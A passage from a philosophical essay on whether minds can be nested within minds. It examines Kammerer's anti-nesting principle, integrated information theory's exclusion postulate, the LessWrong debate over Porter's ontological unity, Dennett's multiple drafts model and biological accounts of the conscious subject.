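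Block rejected this version too, because of a thought experiment about people much smaller than electrons. In a distant part of the universe, these people build spaceships the size of our elementary particles and fly them in ways that mimic our kind of matter. You settle there without knowing this, eat the food and breathe the air. After a few years, you consist mostly of their spaceships. Your synapses work exactly as before, so Block thinks you would still feel pain, although your body now depends on the activity of countless conscious pilots. He concludes that what matters is how the minds of the parts contribute to the working of the whole.

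### Kammerer's restricted principle

François Kammerer's principle, in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*, is about exactly this contribution. Roughly, a whole is not conscious if it acts like a conscious thing only because some of its parts are conscious of it. Suppose a whole has an organisation that would normally be enough for some conscious state. According to Kammerer, it lacks that state if at least one part has a role that meets two conditions:

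- (A) The role requires the part to have conscious mental states about the whole, such as beliefs about what it is or what it should do.
- (B) If no part performed a role of that kind, the whole would no longer have an organisation sufficient for the state.

The United States meets both conditions. Its citizens think about the country, and Kammerer argues that it would lose its complex behaviour if beings with no idea of the country replaced them. The antheads remain conscious because their insects have no thoughts about the mammoth-like creature they make up, and because ordinary neurons could do the same work. A person whose neurons are replaced by tiny conscious creatures also remains conscious, because ordinary neurons could do what the creatures do.

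Kammerer's principle therefore permits some nested minds. It even seems to permit a mind in Block's nation of China example, since each citizen needs only a radio and a rule to follow, and a simple relay could replace her. A functionalist who wants to rule out this case, the best-known example of a group mind, would need another argument.

The principle applies to particular conscious states as well as to consciousness as a whole. Suppose the tiny creatures in someone's head decide to make her talk about a theorem that no human could understand. If they have to keep intervening, and have to think about her to do it, Kammerer says she has no conscious thoughts about the theorem, though she still hears herself talking. If they rewire her brain once and then leave it alone, she can have such thoughts, because the creatures caused her new organisation but are not part of it.

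Kammerer justifies this with a version of Occam's razor, on which we should not ascribe consciousness to something if the mental states of other subjects already explain its behaviour. This is why nobody thinks a puppet is conscious when a person is moving it. The same principle applies to the official statements of national outrage discussed earlier, because conscious officials write them.

Schwitzgebel says he has not seen a better defence of an anti-nesting principle, but he has three concerns. One is that his main claim was about groups of people in general, and Kammerer allows that some groups might be conscious. The principle might not even apply to the United States. By "the United States", Schwitzgebel means a concrete thing that may include people, their computers and perhaps the air between them, and it isn't clear that citizens ever think about that thing when they think about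 their country.

The word "requires" raises another concern. Leo belongs to a conscious group and manages the video feeds that let it see part of an ocean trench. On Monday he doesn't know the group exists. On Tuesday he finds out but carries on as before. On Wednesday he is depressed and continues only because he thinks of what the group would lose if he stopped. On Thursday he feels better. If motivation counts, his thoughts about the group are required only on Wednesday, so the group goes blind to that part of the trench for a day. Yet Leo handles the feeds the same way all week, and the group's behaviour does not change.

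Kammerer could reply that what matters is whether the job requires such thoughts, not whether Leo has them, and that anyone could manage the feeds without knowing about the group. Schwitzgebel expects this reply and thinks it makes condition A almost impossible to meet, because functionalists believe that any task breaks down into simple steps that need no consciousness. But that conclusion seems hasty. If a large team of simple devices did everything a president does, a functionalist should say that the team as a whole had beliefs about the country. The president's job would still require such beliefs, while Leo's would not. Many jobs will fall between the two, though, and Schwitzgebel's worry still applies to them.

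His last concern is that Kammerer's razor rules out too much. The activity of a person's cells might explain everything she does, but we don't conclude that she has no mind. If Kammerer limits the razor to cases where the competing explanation is itself mental, he needs to say why. Group-level explanations can also be simpler. For example, saying that an army landed on one beach because it offered the clearest route to the capital is far shorter than explaining the landing through the motives of every general and private.

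### Two units that copy each other

Kammerer's principle is meant to be added to other theories of consciousness. Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi has developed since 2004, already includes an anti-nesting rule. It also offers a measure of how unified a system is, which a very small system can illustrate.

Suppose a system has two units, each either on or off. At every step, each unit copies the other's previous state. If we know nothing about the pair's previous state, there are four equally likely possibilities. But if we know that the first unit is now on and the second is off, we can infer that the first was off and the second was on a moment ago. The pair's present state reduces the four possibilities to one, which is two bits of information about its past.

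Next consider the first unit alone. Its present state shows what the second unit was doing, but reveals nothing about what the first was doing, so it gives zero bits about its own past. The same is true of the second unit. The integrated information, written φ in this simple form, is what the whole fixes about its past beyond what the parts fix about theirs:

$$\phi = 2 - 0 - 0 = 2 \text{ bits}$$

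If each unit copied itself instead, the pair's state would still fix two bits about its past. But each unit would fix one of those bits on its own, so φ would be 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, and the information would belong to two separate things.

Griffith (2014), in *A Principled Infotheoretic φ-like Measure*, gives the general formula. With $X$ for a system's earlier state, $Y$ for its later state and $I$ for the information each gives about the other, φ averaged over the system's states is

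$$\langle\phi\rangle = I(X:Y) - \sum_i I(X_i:Y_i)$$

where $X_i$ and $Y_i$ are the earlier and later states of part $i$. A system of more than two units can be divided in many ways. The measure uses the division at what *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems* calls the "weakest link", where the parts are most independent, after an adjustment for their size.

This solves one part of the boundary problem. Suppose we add a third unit that only copies itself. The three units together fix three bits, but the original pair fixes two and the third unit fixes one, so we lose nothing by cutting the third unit off, and the trio's φ is zero. A brain and a hat would score close to zero for the same reason, and so would two people on different continents who never affect each other.

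The early version of φ gave some odd results. Griffith describes a two-unit network whose φ in one state is 2.58 bits, although its two units can carry only two bits together. He also compares four networks of four units. One, in which each unit just passes its state to the next around a ring, scores 2 bits. Another, in which every unit responds to all four in its own way, scores only 1.65 bits. Griffith thinks the latter network is more integrated in any ordinary sense, and he proposes a different measure.

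φ is also hard to calculate. The number of possible divisions grows so quickly as a system gets larger that Griffith puts the limit for an exhaustive search at about 32 units, even on a supercomputer. Nobody can calculate φ for a whole human brain, so any value for a real person is a guess based on smaller models or indirect signs.

### The current version of the theory

Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, start from experience instead of networks. They list the properties they think every conceivable experience has: it exists for its subject and is specific, unitary, definite and structured. They then look for corresponding properties in whatever physically supports the experience.

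Albantakis and colleagues start, like Porter, from the claim that an experience is one whole, but they draw different conclusions. For them, to exist physically is to have cause–effect power, the ability to affect things and be affected by them. If we cannot divide a set of units without losing some of this power, the set is one thing in the only physical sense they recognise. Porter would say that it is still a system of many things. Albantakis and colleagues go further and identify an experience with the complete cause–effect structure of the right set of units.

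Version 4.0 also changes the mathematics. The early measure was based only on what a system's present state reveals about its past, whereas the current one includes the state's future effects as well. It also uses a new measure of information, designed to fit the theory's other requirements. The copying pair's two bits are therefore not its score in the current theory.

The way of cutting a system has also changed. In *System Integrated Information*, a cut can remove a part's inputs, its outputs or both. Each part of a conscious system must both affect the rest and be affected by it. A one-way chain fails this test because its first unit receives nothing from the others.

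The system's φ determines where its boundary is. A separate quantity, Φ, adds up the φ of all the smaller causal distinctions and relations within that boundary, and is supposed to give the amount of consciousness. *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power*, published in 2026, revises the mathematics again and treats a single unit as a whole by definition, since it has no parts to separate.

### The exclusion postulate

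Integration alone would not limit the number of minds. A brain without one of its neurons is nearly as integrated as the whole brain, and so are billions of other overlapping sets of neurons. Under IIT's exclusion postulate, only the system with the highest φ among those that share units is conscious. Fekete and colleagues thought searching a brain for peaks in a measure of consciousness was ad hoc, but IIT makes such a peak part of what it is to be a subject.

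Albantakis and colleagues derive the postulate from the claim that every experience is definite. Someone who wakes in a white bedroom sees the whole scene in front of her, not just its left half, and doesn't see the wall behind her head. This seems true, but it is a fact about the contents of her experience. It does not rule out a second experience, equally definite but with different contents, that belongs to a larger or smaller system overlapping with her. A believer in nested minds can therefore accept the claim and reject the postulate.

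Tononi has also defended the postulate with Occam's razor and with the apparent absurdity of two people forming a group mind by talking. *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* argues that neither defense is convincing. Tononi grants a tiny amount of consciousness to a photodiode, so it is strange for him to rely on our reluctance to grant some to a group. As for Occam's razor, it is often unclear which things are "unnecessary" when one is part of another. Once we accept that a proton and an electron exist, we don't usually call the hydrogen atom they form unnecessary.

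The rule also implies that people could stop being conscious by becoming part of a group mind, which many will find worse than group minds themselves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ann's brain and Bob's brain each have a φ of 10, and the two together have a φ of 3. Ann and Bob then each have a mind. If better communication between their brains raised the pair's φ to 11, the pair would have the only mind, and neither Ann nor Bob would be conscious.

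Schwitzgebel gives the example of a national election. With enough voters and enough different questions on the ballot, it could in principle make the electorate more integrated than any voter's brain. All the voters would then lose consciousness, while continuing to talk and behave as before. This should happen at the exact point where the electorate's integration exceeds that of any voter's brain, and a single postal vote could be enough to reach it.

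Signals between people are much sparser than those inside a brain, so a defender of IIT can reasonably doubt that any existing group comes close. That makes the election case unlikely, but the theory still implies that whether someone is conscious can depend on how strangers are connected to her. On Kammerer's view, however, the citizens always keep their minds, and the only question is whether the country has one.

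### The conscious grid

In 2014, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that IIT assigns very high Φ to simple arrangements of logic gates that do nothing useful. *Fixed Buckets Can’t (Phenomenally) Bind* recounts the exchange that followed, including the case of a flat grid of XOR gates. An XOR gate turns on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. If every gate in the grid is off, they all stay off. But Φ depends on what the gates would do if someone changed their states, so an inactive grid can have a high score. The score also grows with the size of the grid, so under IIT a large enough grid would be more conscious than any human.

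Aaronson took this as a refutation. Tononi accepted the result in a 14-page reply and said that the grid would be conscious. He compared its experience to staring at a blank wall, which can be vivid even though nothing is happening. He also said that neither a single line of XOR gates nor the cerebellum, the densely packed structure at the back of the brain, would be conscious. The difference between the line and the grid makes sense because we can divide a line of any length by cutting it at one point, but the larger a grid is, the more connections we have to cut to divide it in half.

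Aaronson was not persuaded. He noted that people can also stare at a rope, and this hadn't convinced Tononi that lines are conscious. The comparison with the wall is weak evidence because a person who stares at a wall still has a brain full of activity. Her experience may have little structure, but that doesn't show that a grid with little activity has any experience.

A LessWrong reader quoted in the same post added that, if only structure matters, an unplugged neural network built from suitable hardware would be as conscious as a running one, and people would stay conscious for some time after death. IIT has a better defence against this objection. The gates in the grid are off, but they would still respond if someone changed an input. Units without power may no longer respond, and they would then lack the cause–effect power that the theory requires.

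How much the grid counts against IIT depends on how much we trust our intuitions about what could be conscious. Schwitzgebel asks materialists to take a conscious nation seriously despite such intuitions, so it would be inconsistent to dismiss the grid just for being strange. But his antheads talk about their experiences and solve problems. The grid does neither, so a functionalist has no reason to think it has a mind unless she already accepts IIT.

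### Whether the maximum does anything

In *Fixed Buckets Can't (Phenomenally) Bind*, Gómez-Emilsson raises a different objection to the exclusion postulate. To find the maximum, someone has to examine every candidate system and compare the results. The neurons don't do this, so he thinks the boundary of a mind would depend on an outside judge. This part of the objection fails because a system can be the maximum without anyone comparing it with the others.

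His stronger claim is that being the maximum has no effect on what a system does. Neurons fire according to local conditions, and they would fire in the same way if a different system had the maximum φ. Suppose engineers run a huge number of fibres between Ann's brain and Bob's, and the fibres carry no signals for a minute. As in the inactive grid, connections can raise φ even when nothing passes along them. If the pair's φ now exceeds Ann's, she is no longer a conscious subject. Yet every cell in her brain does what it would have done without the fibres, so she would still say yes if asked whether she was conscious.

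This is awkward for a theory that equates existence with cause–effect power. Albantakis and colleagues could answer that an experience is identical to a cause–effect structure, and so has all the structure's effects. Ann's neurons would then act as parts of a larger subject when the pair becomes the maximum. That would explain how experience can have effects in general, but not why Ann's own experience should vanish when her neurons are doing the same things for the same immediate reasons.

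Gómez-Emilsson says that Christof Koch and other supporters of IIT have stressed in conversation that the mathematics can be applied to fields or any other set of states, not only to separate cells. This is relevant to Gómez-Emilsson's complaint about systems with fixed units, but does not answer the one about the maximum.

He and Chris Percy raised a further problem in a 2025 paper, which the post summarises. The set of neurons with the highest φ may change from moment to moment as brain activity changes. If a subject is whichever set has the highest φ, it is unclear what happens to the subject when that set changes. A small change might be like a person losing a few cells. But if the new set had no neurons in common with the old one, one subject would seem to have ended and another begun. The new subject might notice nothing, because it would still have access to the brain's memories. Kant's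 row of balls, each passing on its motion to the next, illustrates how such a series could feel like one continuous life. A brain that obeyed the exclusion postulate might therefore have many minds within a few hours, though never two at once.

### Testing the theory on brains

Nobody can calculate Φ for a brain, so experimenters have to test more indirect predictions. The best-known attempt is an adversarial collaboration that the Cogitate Consortium published in 2025. Supporters of two rival theories, IIT and global workspace theory, agreed in advance on an experiment and on what would count against each theory.

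The consortium showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The researchers recorded brain activity with magnetic resonance imaging, magnetic sensors outside the head, and electrodes that some patients already had inside their skulls for medical reasons. Supporters of IIT expected the back of the cortex to carry information about what a person was seeing, and areas there to stay synchronised with one another, for as long as the person saw it. Supporters of global workspace theory expected the front of the brain to carry the information too, with a burst of activity when an image appeared and another when it disappeared.

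Both theories had mixed results. Areas at the back of the brain carried information about the images, and some stayed active as long as an image was visible. But the researchers did not find the lasting synchrony among those areas that IIT's supporters had predicted. The front of the brain carried only some of the information, and the expected burst of activity at the end of an image was mostly missing.

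The missing synchrony counts against IIT's account of how the brain supports visual experience. It has less bearing on how many minds a brain contains, because the study did not measure φ or compare overlapping systems. Someone who accepted the rest of IIT but dropped the exclusion postulate could have made the same predictions about the back of the cortex and also claimed that smaller systems within it are conscious.

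### Causal liability

Khadangi (2026), in *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, a paper from September, looks for the subject in a process's history instead of a peak in a measure. Afshin Khadangi is mainly concerned with artificial systems, but his criterion applies to anything. He begins with a fallacy about parts and wholes. Suppose that for every sign of consciousness, something in a system has it. It doesn't follow that there is one thing that has them all:

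$$\forall i\, \exists x_i\, I_i(x_i) \;\not\Rightarrow\; \exists x\, \forall i\, I_i(x)$$

The Census Bureau monitors the population and the army steers around mountains, but the case for a conscious United States needs a reason to treat these as abilities of one subject. Schwitzgebel could fairly reply that different regions of a brain also do different jobs. Both sides therefore need to explain what makes something a single subject of experience.

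Khadangi's answer is "causal liability". A process is liable in this sense if the distinctions it draws limit what it can do later, and nothing else can take on those consequences in its place. If a woman decides to touch a hot pan, the burn affects how she uses her hand and what she does near stoves. A perfect copy of her, made the next day, would have the same scar and the same memory, but the copy's decision would not have caused them. He sets out four conditions:

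- Continuity: each state of the process comes from its earlier states through an unbroken physical chain.
- Endogenous partition: the process itself settles which of several possible continuations occurs.
- Recursive self-consequence: what it settles now affects the conditions under which it settles something later.
- Non-delegable inheritance: the consequences stay within that same physical history.

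Khadangi claims that processes that meet all four conditions are candidates for having experiences. His stronger claim, which he calls a conjecture, is that meeting the conditions is necessary and sufficient for being a minimal subject. He does not claim to explain why an experience feels as it does.

His experiments on language models test only the weaker claim. When he forced a model to make one choice instead of another, its later behaviour changed in lasting ways. An original and its copy behaved identically when the random elements in their processing matched. He also rebuilt a model's state from a stored record and counted this as a break in continuity, but that was a rule of the experiment, not a finding. He says the results provide no evidence that the models are conscious.

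The stronger claim would make minds very common. For example, a thermostat switches on a heater, which changes the temperature the thermostat responds to next. Khadangi says that altering one's own future is not enough, but the thermostat's earlier switching affects its later switching, and it isn't obvious which of the four conditions the thermostat fails.

The same difficulty arises with neurons, brains and countries. A neuron's firing changes how readily it fires again, and a brain's decisions change what it can decide later. A country that elects a government bears the consequences, and no other country can bear them on its behalf. Each seems to have a continuous history, and the smaller histories are parts of the larger ones. Under IIT, we would choose between them by comparing their φ. Khadangi's four conditions do not by themselves rank one overlapping process above another, so if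 a neuron, a brain and a country all met them, his conjecture would imply three nested subjects unless he added a rule to exclude two of them.

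## Critics who reject both nested minds and ontological unity

Functionalists hold that a mind exists wherever the right organisation exists, while Porter holds that only a special kind of physical whole can be a mind. Some critics reject both views, arguing that once we know why a person believes she is a single subject, no further fact about her unity needs explaining. Others accept that subjects exist but identify them with living organisms. On their view, a network of signals is not enough to make a subject, and a new kind of physical whole is unnecessary.

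### Why people say their experience is unified

When Porter defended his view on LessWrong, several readers asked how he could know it was true. William Sawin, who argued with him for almost a month, said that whatever Porter typed about his experience must have had a physical cause that ran back through his fingers and up a nerve to his brain. Nothing along that path seemed to depend on which things in the brain were ontologically fundamental.

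Sawin was talking about consciousness in general, but the argument applies easily to unity:

1. People believe and say that their experience is unified.
2. Ordinary causes in the brain fully explain why they believe and say this.
3. If a principle that binds experiences together is not among those causes, people would believe and say the same things without it.
4. So their belief in their own unity is no evidence for such a principle.

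Sawin also described a machine that could perceive the world, draw inferences about it and talk. Its direct perceptions would probably seem to it completely different from its inferences. It would insist that the colours of its pixels could not just be electrical impulses, although that is all they were. Porter answered that computation alone gives a machine no reason to insist on this. His example was Cyc, a large database of facts and rules in which the symbol for Cyc itself is handled like any other unless a programmer arranges otherwise. Sawin asked whether anything prevented a machine from insisting on it. This is the better question, because the argument needs only one possible machine that makes the same claims we do without having what Porter thinks we have.

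Sawin was also suspicious of Porter's claim that self-awareness has a non-causal structure. Porter replied that something with such a structure can still have causes and effects. The items in a causal chain are causally related, but each can have an inner structure of another kind. For example, particles arranged in space have a spatial structure, and they still affect things.

This is a good answer to the charge that non-causal structure is suspicious in itself. The shape of a key is spatial, and it explains why a lock opens, but only because a key with a different shape would not have turned. Porter's unity can explain why we believe in unity only if it makes a similar difference, so that a brain without it would tend to produce different beliefs.

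Porter's quantum theory could in principle meet this condition. He places the self where the causal chain from the senses ends and the chain to the muscles begins. An entangled system in that position could affect what a person says. However, he admits that his sketch is very vague, and nobody has found such a system. If he fell back on property dualism, he would lose even this answer, because ions and membranes alone would produce every report.

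Sawin tried to rule out the quantum answer by considering whether a creature has large-scale entanglement in its brain (1), is conscious (2) and says it is conscious (3). Porter needs 1 and 2 to be correlated, and everyone should want 2 and 3 to be correlated. But Sawin saw no physical mechanism that would connect 1 with 3, so he concluded that 1 and 2 were not correlated either.

Correlations do not always carry over in this way. If $r_{12}$ is the correlation between 1 and 2, and so on, the lowest possible value of $r_{13}$ is

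$$r_{12}\,r_{23} - \sqrt{(1-r_{12}^2)(1-r_{23}^2)}$$

If the first two correlations are both 0.6, this lower bound is −0.28, so 1 and 3 could be uncorrelated. If both are 0.9, it is 0.62. Porter thinks that a conscious state simply is a certain kind of entangled state, which makes $r_{12}$ very high. He therefore can't answer the argument by saying that correlations don't carry over. He has to say that there is a mechanism, and his self between the senses and the muscles is supposed to be one. The argument doesn't refute him, but it shows that his view requires entanglement to affect speech.

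Porter could reply that functionalists have the same problem, since he thinks large-scale states of a brain, like the temperature of a gas, are only summaries and cause nothing. Sawin answered that we test whether something is a cause by asking what would happen if we changed it and held everything else constant. We can do this with temperature by multiplying the velocity of every particle by the same number. Multiplying by $\sqrt{2}$, for example, doubles the temperature of a simple gas. If a balloon with the gas in it would then burst, the temperature made a difference. A functionalist can say the same about the way a brain combines a sight with a sound, so this combination could cause a woman to say that she experiences both together.

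### What would the right ontology let anyone do?

Another LessWrong commenter, TheOtherDave, asked what anyone would gain by accepting Porter's ontology. If we met aliens who had correctly explained experience in terms of quantum monads, what could they do that we can't? And if they claimed to have such an explanation but refused to share it, what about them would be evidence that they were telling the truth?

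He credited Porter with predicting that entanglement matters to conscious thought, and asked if there was anything else. Porter replied that he should take more interest in how severe the problem of consciousness is. Porter said that physics describes a world with the same structure as the one we experience, but that sharing a structure doesn't make the two identical, and the experienced world is the one we are trying to explain.

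TheOtherDave didn't find it obvious that an arrangement of particles can't be an experience of colour. He thought such an experience was one of the states that particles in space can get into, like a head cold or a fondness for Romanian literature. He pointed out that it had once seemed equally obvious that matter could not make a living cell. Porter replied that the vitalists had only doubted that the known forces could produce the movements of living things, so they proposed another force. He accepts that particles can produce a person's movements, but doubts that any arrangement of them is an experience of red.

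This distinguishes Porter from the vitalists, but it also makes TheOtherDave's question harder to answer. If the missing ingredient is not needed to explain behaviour, understanding it might not help anyone predict anything. An ontology with no practical use could still be true, but the case for this one would then rest on Porter's judgement that experience could not be an arrangement of particles, and Sawin's machine would make the same judgement.

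Another commenter asked why the part of physics that Porter labels "consciousness" should be conscious. The same question arises for any entangled state or closed region of a field. The critic can accept Porter's view that things have an inner nature that physics leaves out, and still ask why this part of the brain has an experience and the rest does not.

The argument from report also raises a problem for the critics. If ordinary causes explain why we claim to be unified, they presumably explain why we claim to be conscious too. Sawin accepted this and said that we have no evidence for consciousness. He supposed that he was an eliminative materialist about what ultimately exists. Porter thought this was the opposite mistake to believing in a god who does not exist, and just as bad. A functionalist can avoid the problem because she defines being conscious as having states with certain causes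 and effects, including effects on what people say. The argument is therefore a much stronger objection to ontological unity than to nested minds.

### Multiple drafts

Daniel Dennett's theory casts doubt on both nested minds and ontological unity. Dennett (1993) thinks that many materialists have rejected Descartes's soul but kept his idea of a place in the brain where it receives messages. They still assume that a stimulus becomes conscious when signals from it reach some central medium in the brain. He calls this assumption Cartesian materialism and the imagined place the Cartesian theater.

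Dennett and Kinsbourne contrast the theater with their own "Multiple Drafts" model. If there were a theater, a person would experience events in the order they arrived there. On the Multiple Drafts model, the brain identifies colors, shapes and movements at different places and times, and it doesn't have to bring the results together and present them again to an inner viewer.

A visual illusion called colour phi shows why they care about timing. An experimenter flashes a red spot and then, a fraction of a second later, a green spot a short distance away. People report seeing one spot that moves and turns green about halfway across. Until the green spot appears, the brain has no information about the second colour or location, so it must work out the middle of the movement after the second flash.

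One explanation is that the person first experienced two separate flashes and her brain then replaced the memory. Another is that her brain delayed the experience until it had added the movement. Dennett calls the first explanation Orwellian, after the rewriting of history, and the second Stalinesque, after show trials with prepared testimony. He thinks that nothing the person says or a scientist finds in her brain could show which is correct. If so, he argues, there is no fact about exactly when the experience began, and no point that a signal must pass to become conscious.

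A defender of ontological unity can reply that a fact may exist even if nobody can discover it. She can also accept everything Dennett says about timing, because a brain might process a colour and a movement at different moments and still produce one experience that includes both. The illusion is good evidence against a simple theater in which things appear in the order they arrive, but weaker evidence against unity.

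In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Dennett says that the brain contains many fragments of narrative at various stages of editing (quoted in Schwitzgebel and Nelson, 2025, *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole Number*). Together they sound as though they came from a single source, so we assume a single agent behind them. He thinks we are too fond of regarding selves as "brain-pearls", concrete things we could count.

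Dennett later compared consciousness to fame. A process in the brain is conscious to the extent that it influences other processes, much as a person is famous to the extent that other people know of her. The process does not have to reach a special place in the brain. Schwitzgebel and Nelson add that someone can be famous in one circle and unknown in another, and that one circle can overlap with or contain another.

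If Dennett is right, it is a mistake to look for a brain-wide quantum state that could serve as the self, because nothing in the brain has to be the self. It would be equally mistaken to ask whether the United States has a subject in addition to its citizens, if the question is about more than how the country is organised and how it represents itself, because even a person has no extra subject in that sense.

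However, this doesn't rule out more modest group minds. Downes (2014), in *Daniel C. Dennett*, quotes Dennett's comparison of a human brain with a termite colony. Most people would say there is nothing it is like to be a colony. Yet a brain is about 100 billion neurons, each "dumber than a termite" and partly independent of the others. Dennett points to one difference, which is that human brains evolved together with culture. A colony that somehow acquired a culture and a story about itself might then differ from a person only in degree.

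### How Tomasik gets from Dennett to nested minds

Tomasik shares Dennett's rejection of the Cartesian theater but thinks it supports the idea of minds within minds. He mentions the competing processes in the brain and research on how complex a clump of cultured brain tissue must be to count as a person. If a clump smaller than a brain is enough, a skull might already contain several minds.

This conclusion doesn't follow from Dennett's premise. The premise implies that no boundary is privileged, and one can respond either by counting what is inside every boundary or by giving up the idea that there is a correct count. Tomasik tends towards counting because he wants to add up everyone's welfare, which requires separate individuals.

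He considers doing without them and evaluating the universe by a single total, such as its kinetic energy, but he can't see why that total would matter ethically. He also considers counting every possible system. With about $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe, there would be about $2^{10^{80}}$ of them, including one made of half his own brain and half the brain of someone on the other side of the planet. In practice he chooses the levels of organisation that stand out, such as the Chinese citizens and their collective brain, and counts the individuals at each level, a procedure he calls "hacky". This makes nested minds a convenient way to do ethics, which is a much weaker claim than Block's opponents would need.

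### Unity as something the brain represents

Illusionists say that consciousness, as philosophers usually define it, does not exist, although our brains represent us as having it. On this view, a brain can represent its states as belonging to one subject even if no such subject exists. Schwitzgebel and Nelson note that one could read Dennett's illusionism as implying that there are never any conscious subjects. They add that some illusionists allow that people are conscious in a weaker sense. Keith Frankish, for example, rejects only phenomenal consciousness in a certain technical sense.

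The philosopher David Rosenthal proposes a related explanation of unity that does not require illusionism. He thinks a mental state is conscious when the person has a further, "higher-order" state that represents it. When a woman sees red and hears a voice, one higher-order state might represent that she herself is seeing red, and another that she herself is hearing a voice. Both represent the same "I", so the sight and the sound seem to belong together. Rosenthal argues that explaining this appearance is enough to explain unity as we experience it.

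The usual reply is that the appearance of unity itself needs explaining. If a sight and a sound appear together, somebody has an appearance that includes both. A brain could have one state representing the sight, another representing the sound and a third representing them as joined, but adding the third does not obviously join the first two. A computer file that lists two other files as parts of the same project does not merge them.

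Porter says that one of the most common ways to avoid the problem is to reduce appearances to an agent's model of the world. He also says that people find unities hard to accept because they are used to thinking in particles and bits, so they can tolerate simple qualities, such as a point of colour, but resist complex wholes. He thinks philosophers who are not committed to materialism, such as Husserl, have noticed these wholes more readily.

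Illusionists will answer that "appears together" just means that the brain judges or represents things as together. In an interview by Frankish and Dennett, Dennett says that people who think science can't explain how experiences feel are mistaking a failure of imagination for an insight into necessity. The dispute is about whether an appearance is anything more than a representation with the right effects. The defenders have a strong point that illusionists still need to explain why unity seems so obvious. But even if an appearance is something more, that would establish only phenomenal unity, not the ontological unity Porter needs.

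### Is ordinary experience unified?

A critic can also question whether experience appears unified most of the time. In *The Disunity of Consciousness in Everyday Experience*, Schwitzgebel (2024) suggests that this appearance may be unusual. The idea came to him while he was driving absent-mindedly, seeing the road, feeling his hands on the wheel and thinking about philosophy. These experiences had little influence on one another, and he asks why we should assume that they were joined.

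Schwitzgebel compares checking whether your experiences are unified to opening a refrigerator. A child may think the light inside is always on because it is on whenever she looks. Similarly, asking yourself whether your experiences are unified might itself unify them, perhaps by making you represent yourself as having them together.

Memory may not help either. A moment ago, you were probably already wondering about unity. If you think back several minutes, you may have forgotten the experience, or you may fill in what your theory leads you to expect. Schwitzgebel thinks it would be better to set a beeper to sound at random and consider the moment just before it does. He tried this a few times and found the question of unity difficult. You can remember three experiences together without having had them together, just as three balls in your hand now may have been in different places a moment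 ago.

He also looked for support in theories of how the mind works. A global workspace would unify experience if it combined everything it broadcast into one representation, and on a higher-order theory, a single higher-order state would do so if it covered everything. But he sees no good reason to add either assumption. If people constantly experience their shoes, background noise, posture, hunger, mood and inner speech, something would have to keep joining a dozen very different experiences, which he thinks goes well beyond the evidence. He suspects experiences are usually unified only to some degree.

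One of Schwitzgebel's readers objected that perhaps experience is always unified and introspection breaks it up. Schwitzgebel took the disagreement as a sign that the answer isn't obvious. Another reader asked whether any unity that introspection produced would have to be an illusion. He replied that it could be real, but that it would be a mistake to assume it had existed before introspection.

The refrigerator comparison convincingly shows that we can't infer constant unity from finding unity whenever we look, though it doesn't show that unity is absent when we aren't looking. His claim that our mental processes are only loosely connected concerns functional binding. Weak functional binding might coexist with phenomenal unity, as it might in Sperling's experiment with letters.

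If Schwitzgebel is right, Porter can no longer assume that an ordinary experience is a whole. But Porter would still want to explain the moments when introspection does unify experience, and he could say that a complex monad forms at those moments.

The suggestion also has an odd effect on the number of minds. Schwitzgebel and Nelson define a subject as a bundle of experiences that are all unified with one another. If the driver's three experiences were completely separate, he was three subjects until he began to think about it. These minds would be side by side rather than nested. Partial unity would avoid this result, but then there might be no definite fact about how many subjects were in the car.

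### Subjects as living organisms

The neuroscientist Anil Seth and the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith link consciousness to biology rather than to computation alone. Seth argued in his 2025 article *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that consciousness probably depends on being alive. He thinks our experiences of emotion and of being a self come from the brain predicting and controlling the condition of the body. Godfrey-Smith emphasises the physical activity of nervous systems, including electrical rhythms across large groups of cells. On his view, a billion people who copied the signals between neurons would leave out much of what a brain does.

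The neuroscientist Romain Brette makes the argument from life in his series of notes on consciousness, which includes *Notes on consciousness. (XI) Why large language models are not conscious*. He asks whether part of his finger and two coins in a fountain in Rome could together be conscious. This seems absurd because, he says, things that do not interact have the same properties together as separately. Some causal integration is therefore necessary for a subject, but he denies that it is sufficient and criticises integrated information theory for treating it as sufficient.

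His explanation gets the physics slightly wrong, because particles can stay entangled after they stop interacting. But this doesn't change the example of the finger and the coins, and the claim that integration is not sufficient doesn't depend on it.

Brette thinks that a theory of consciousness should explain what a subject is, and that theories of life have made more progress on this. In these theories, an organism is a set of processes that keep one another going. A person's heart supplies blood to her lungs, for example, and her lungs supply oxygen to her heart. If enough of these processes stop, the rest stop too. Because an organism has to maintain itself, it has goals, and things can go well or badly for it.

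This is meant to explain why pain is unpleasant, which other theories neglect. A toothache gives a person information about her tooth, but she also wants the pain to stop. Brette argues that integrated information cannot account for this unpleasantness because it gives a system no goals, however much of it the system has. For example, nothing is good or bad for a grid of logic gates, even if its Φ is very high.

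Brette also argues that an experience is an activity, not a state. He uses an example from the television series *Bewitched*, in which a witch twitches her nose and everyone else freezes. When she unfreezes them, they carry on as if no time had passed. If an experience were a brain state, he says, they would have been having the same experience the whole time they were frozen. But a frozen brain can't form a memory of being frozen, so the characters would carry on in the same way even if they had been having that experience. The example makes his view attractive but gives it little support.

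Biological views have a fairly natural account of what makes a person one thing. Her parts keep one another alive, which is a closer relation than exchanging signals. Porter would not be satisfied, because an organism is still made of interacting parts. The dependence is also weaker than he wants, since a heart cell normally dies outside the body but a biologist can keep one alive in a dish.

It is less clear that these views rule out nested minds. A cell also maintains itself, by repairing its membrane and controlling what passes through it, so if self-maintenance were enough to make something a subject, every person would contain trillions of subjects. Brette doesn't claim that it is enough, and he says he doesn't know what is. One could also require a nervous system, which would exclude single cells. But the insects inside Schwitzgebel's antheads are alive and have nervous systems, and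 the antheads themselves are living animals that maintain themselves. Denying that an anthead is a mind made of minds would still require an anti-nesting principle.

Living things are not always clear individuals either. Schwitzgebel and Nelson mention lichens, birch forests that share roots and the partly independent arms of an octopus. A country is a harder case than it may seem, because it maintains itself by replacing its officials, repairing its roads and raising taxes to pay the army that defends its borders. A supporter of the biological view could say that only the citizens are alive and that the country's goals derive from theirs, but she would have to explain why the same is not true of a body and its cells.

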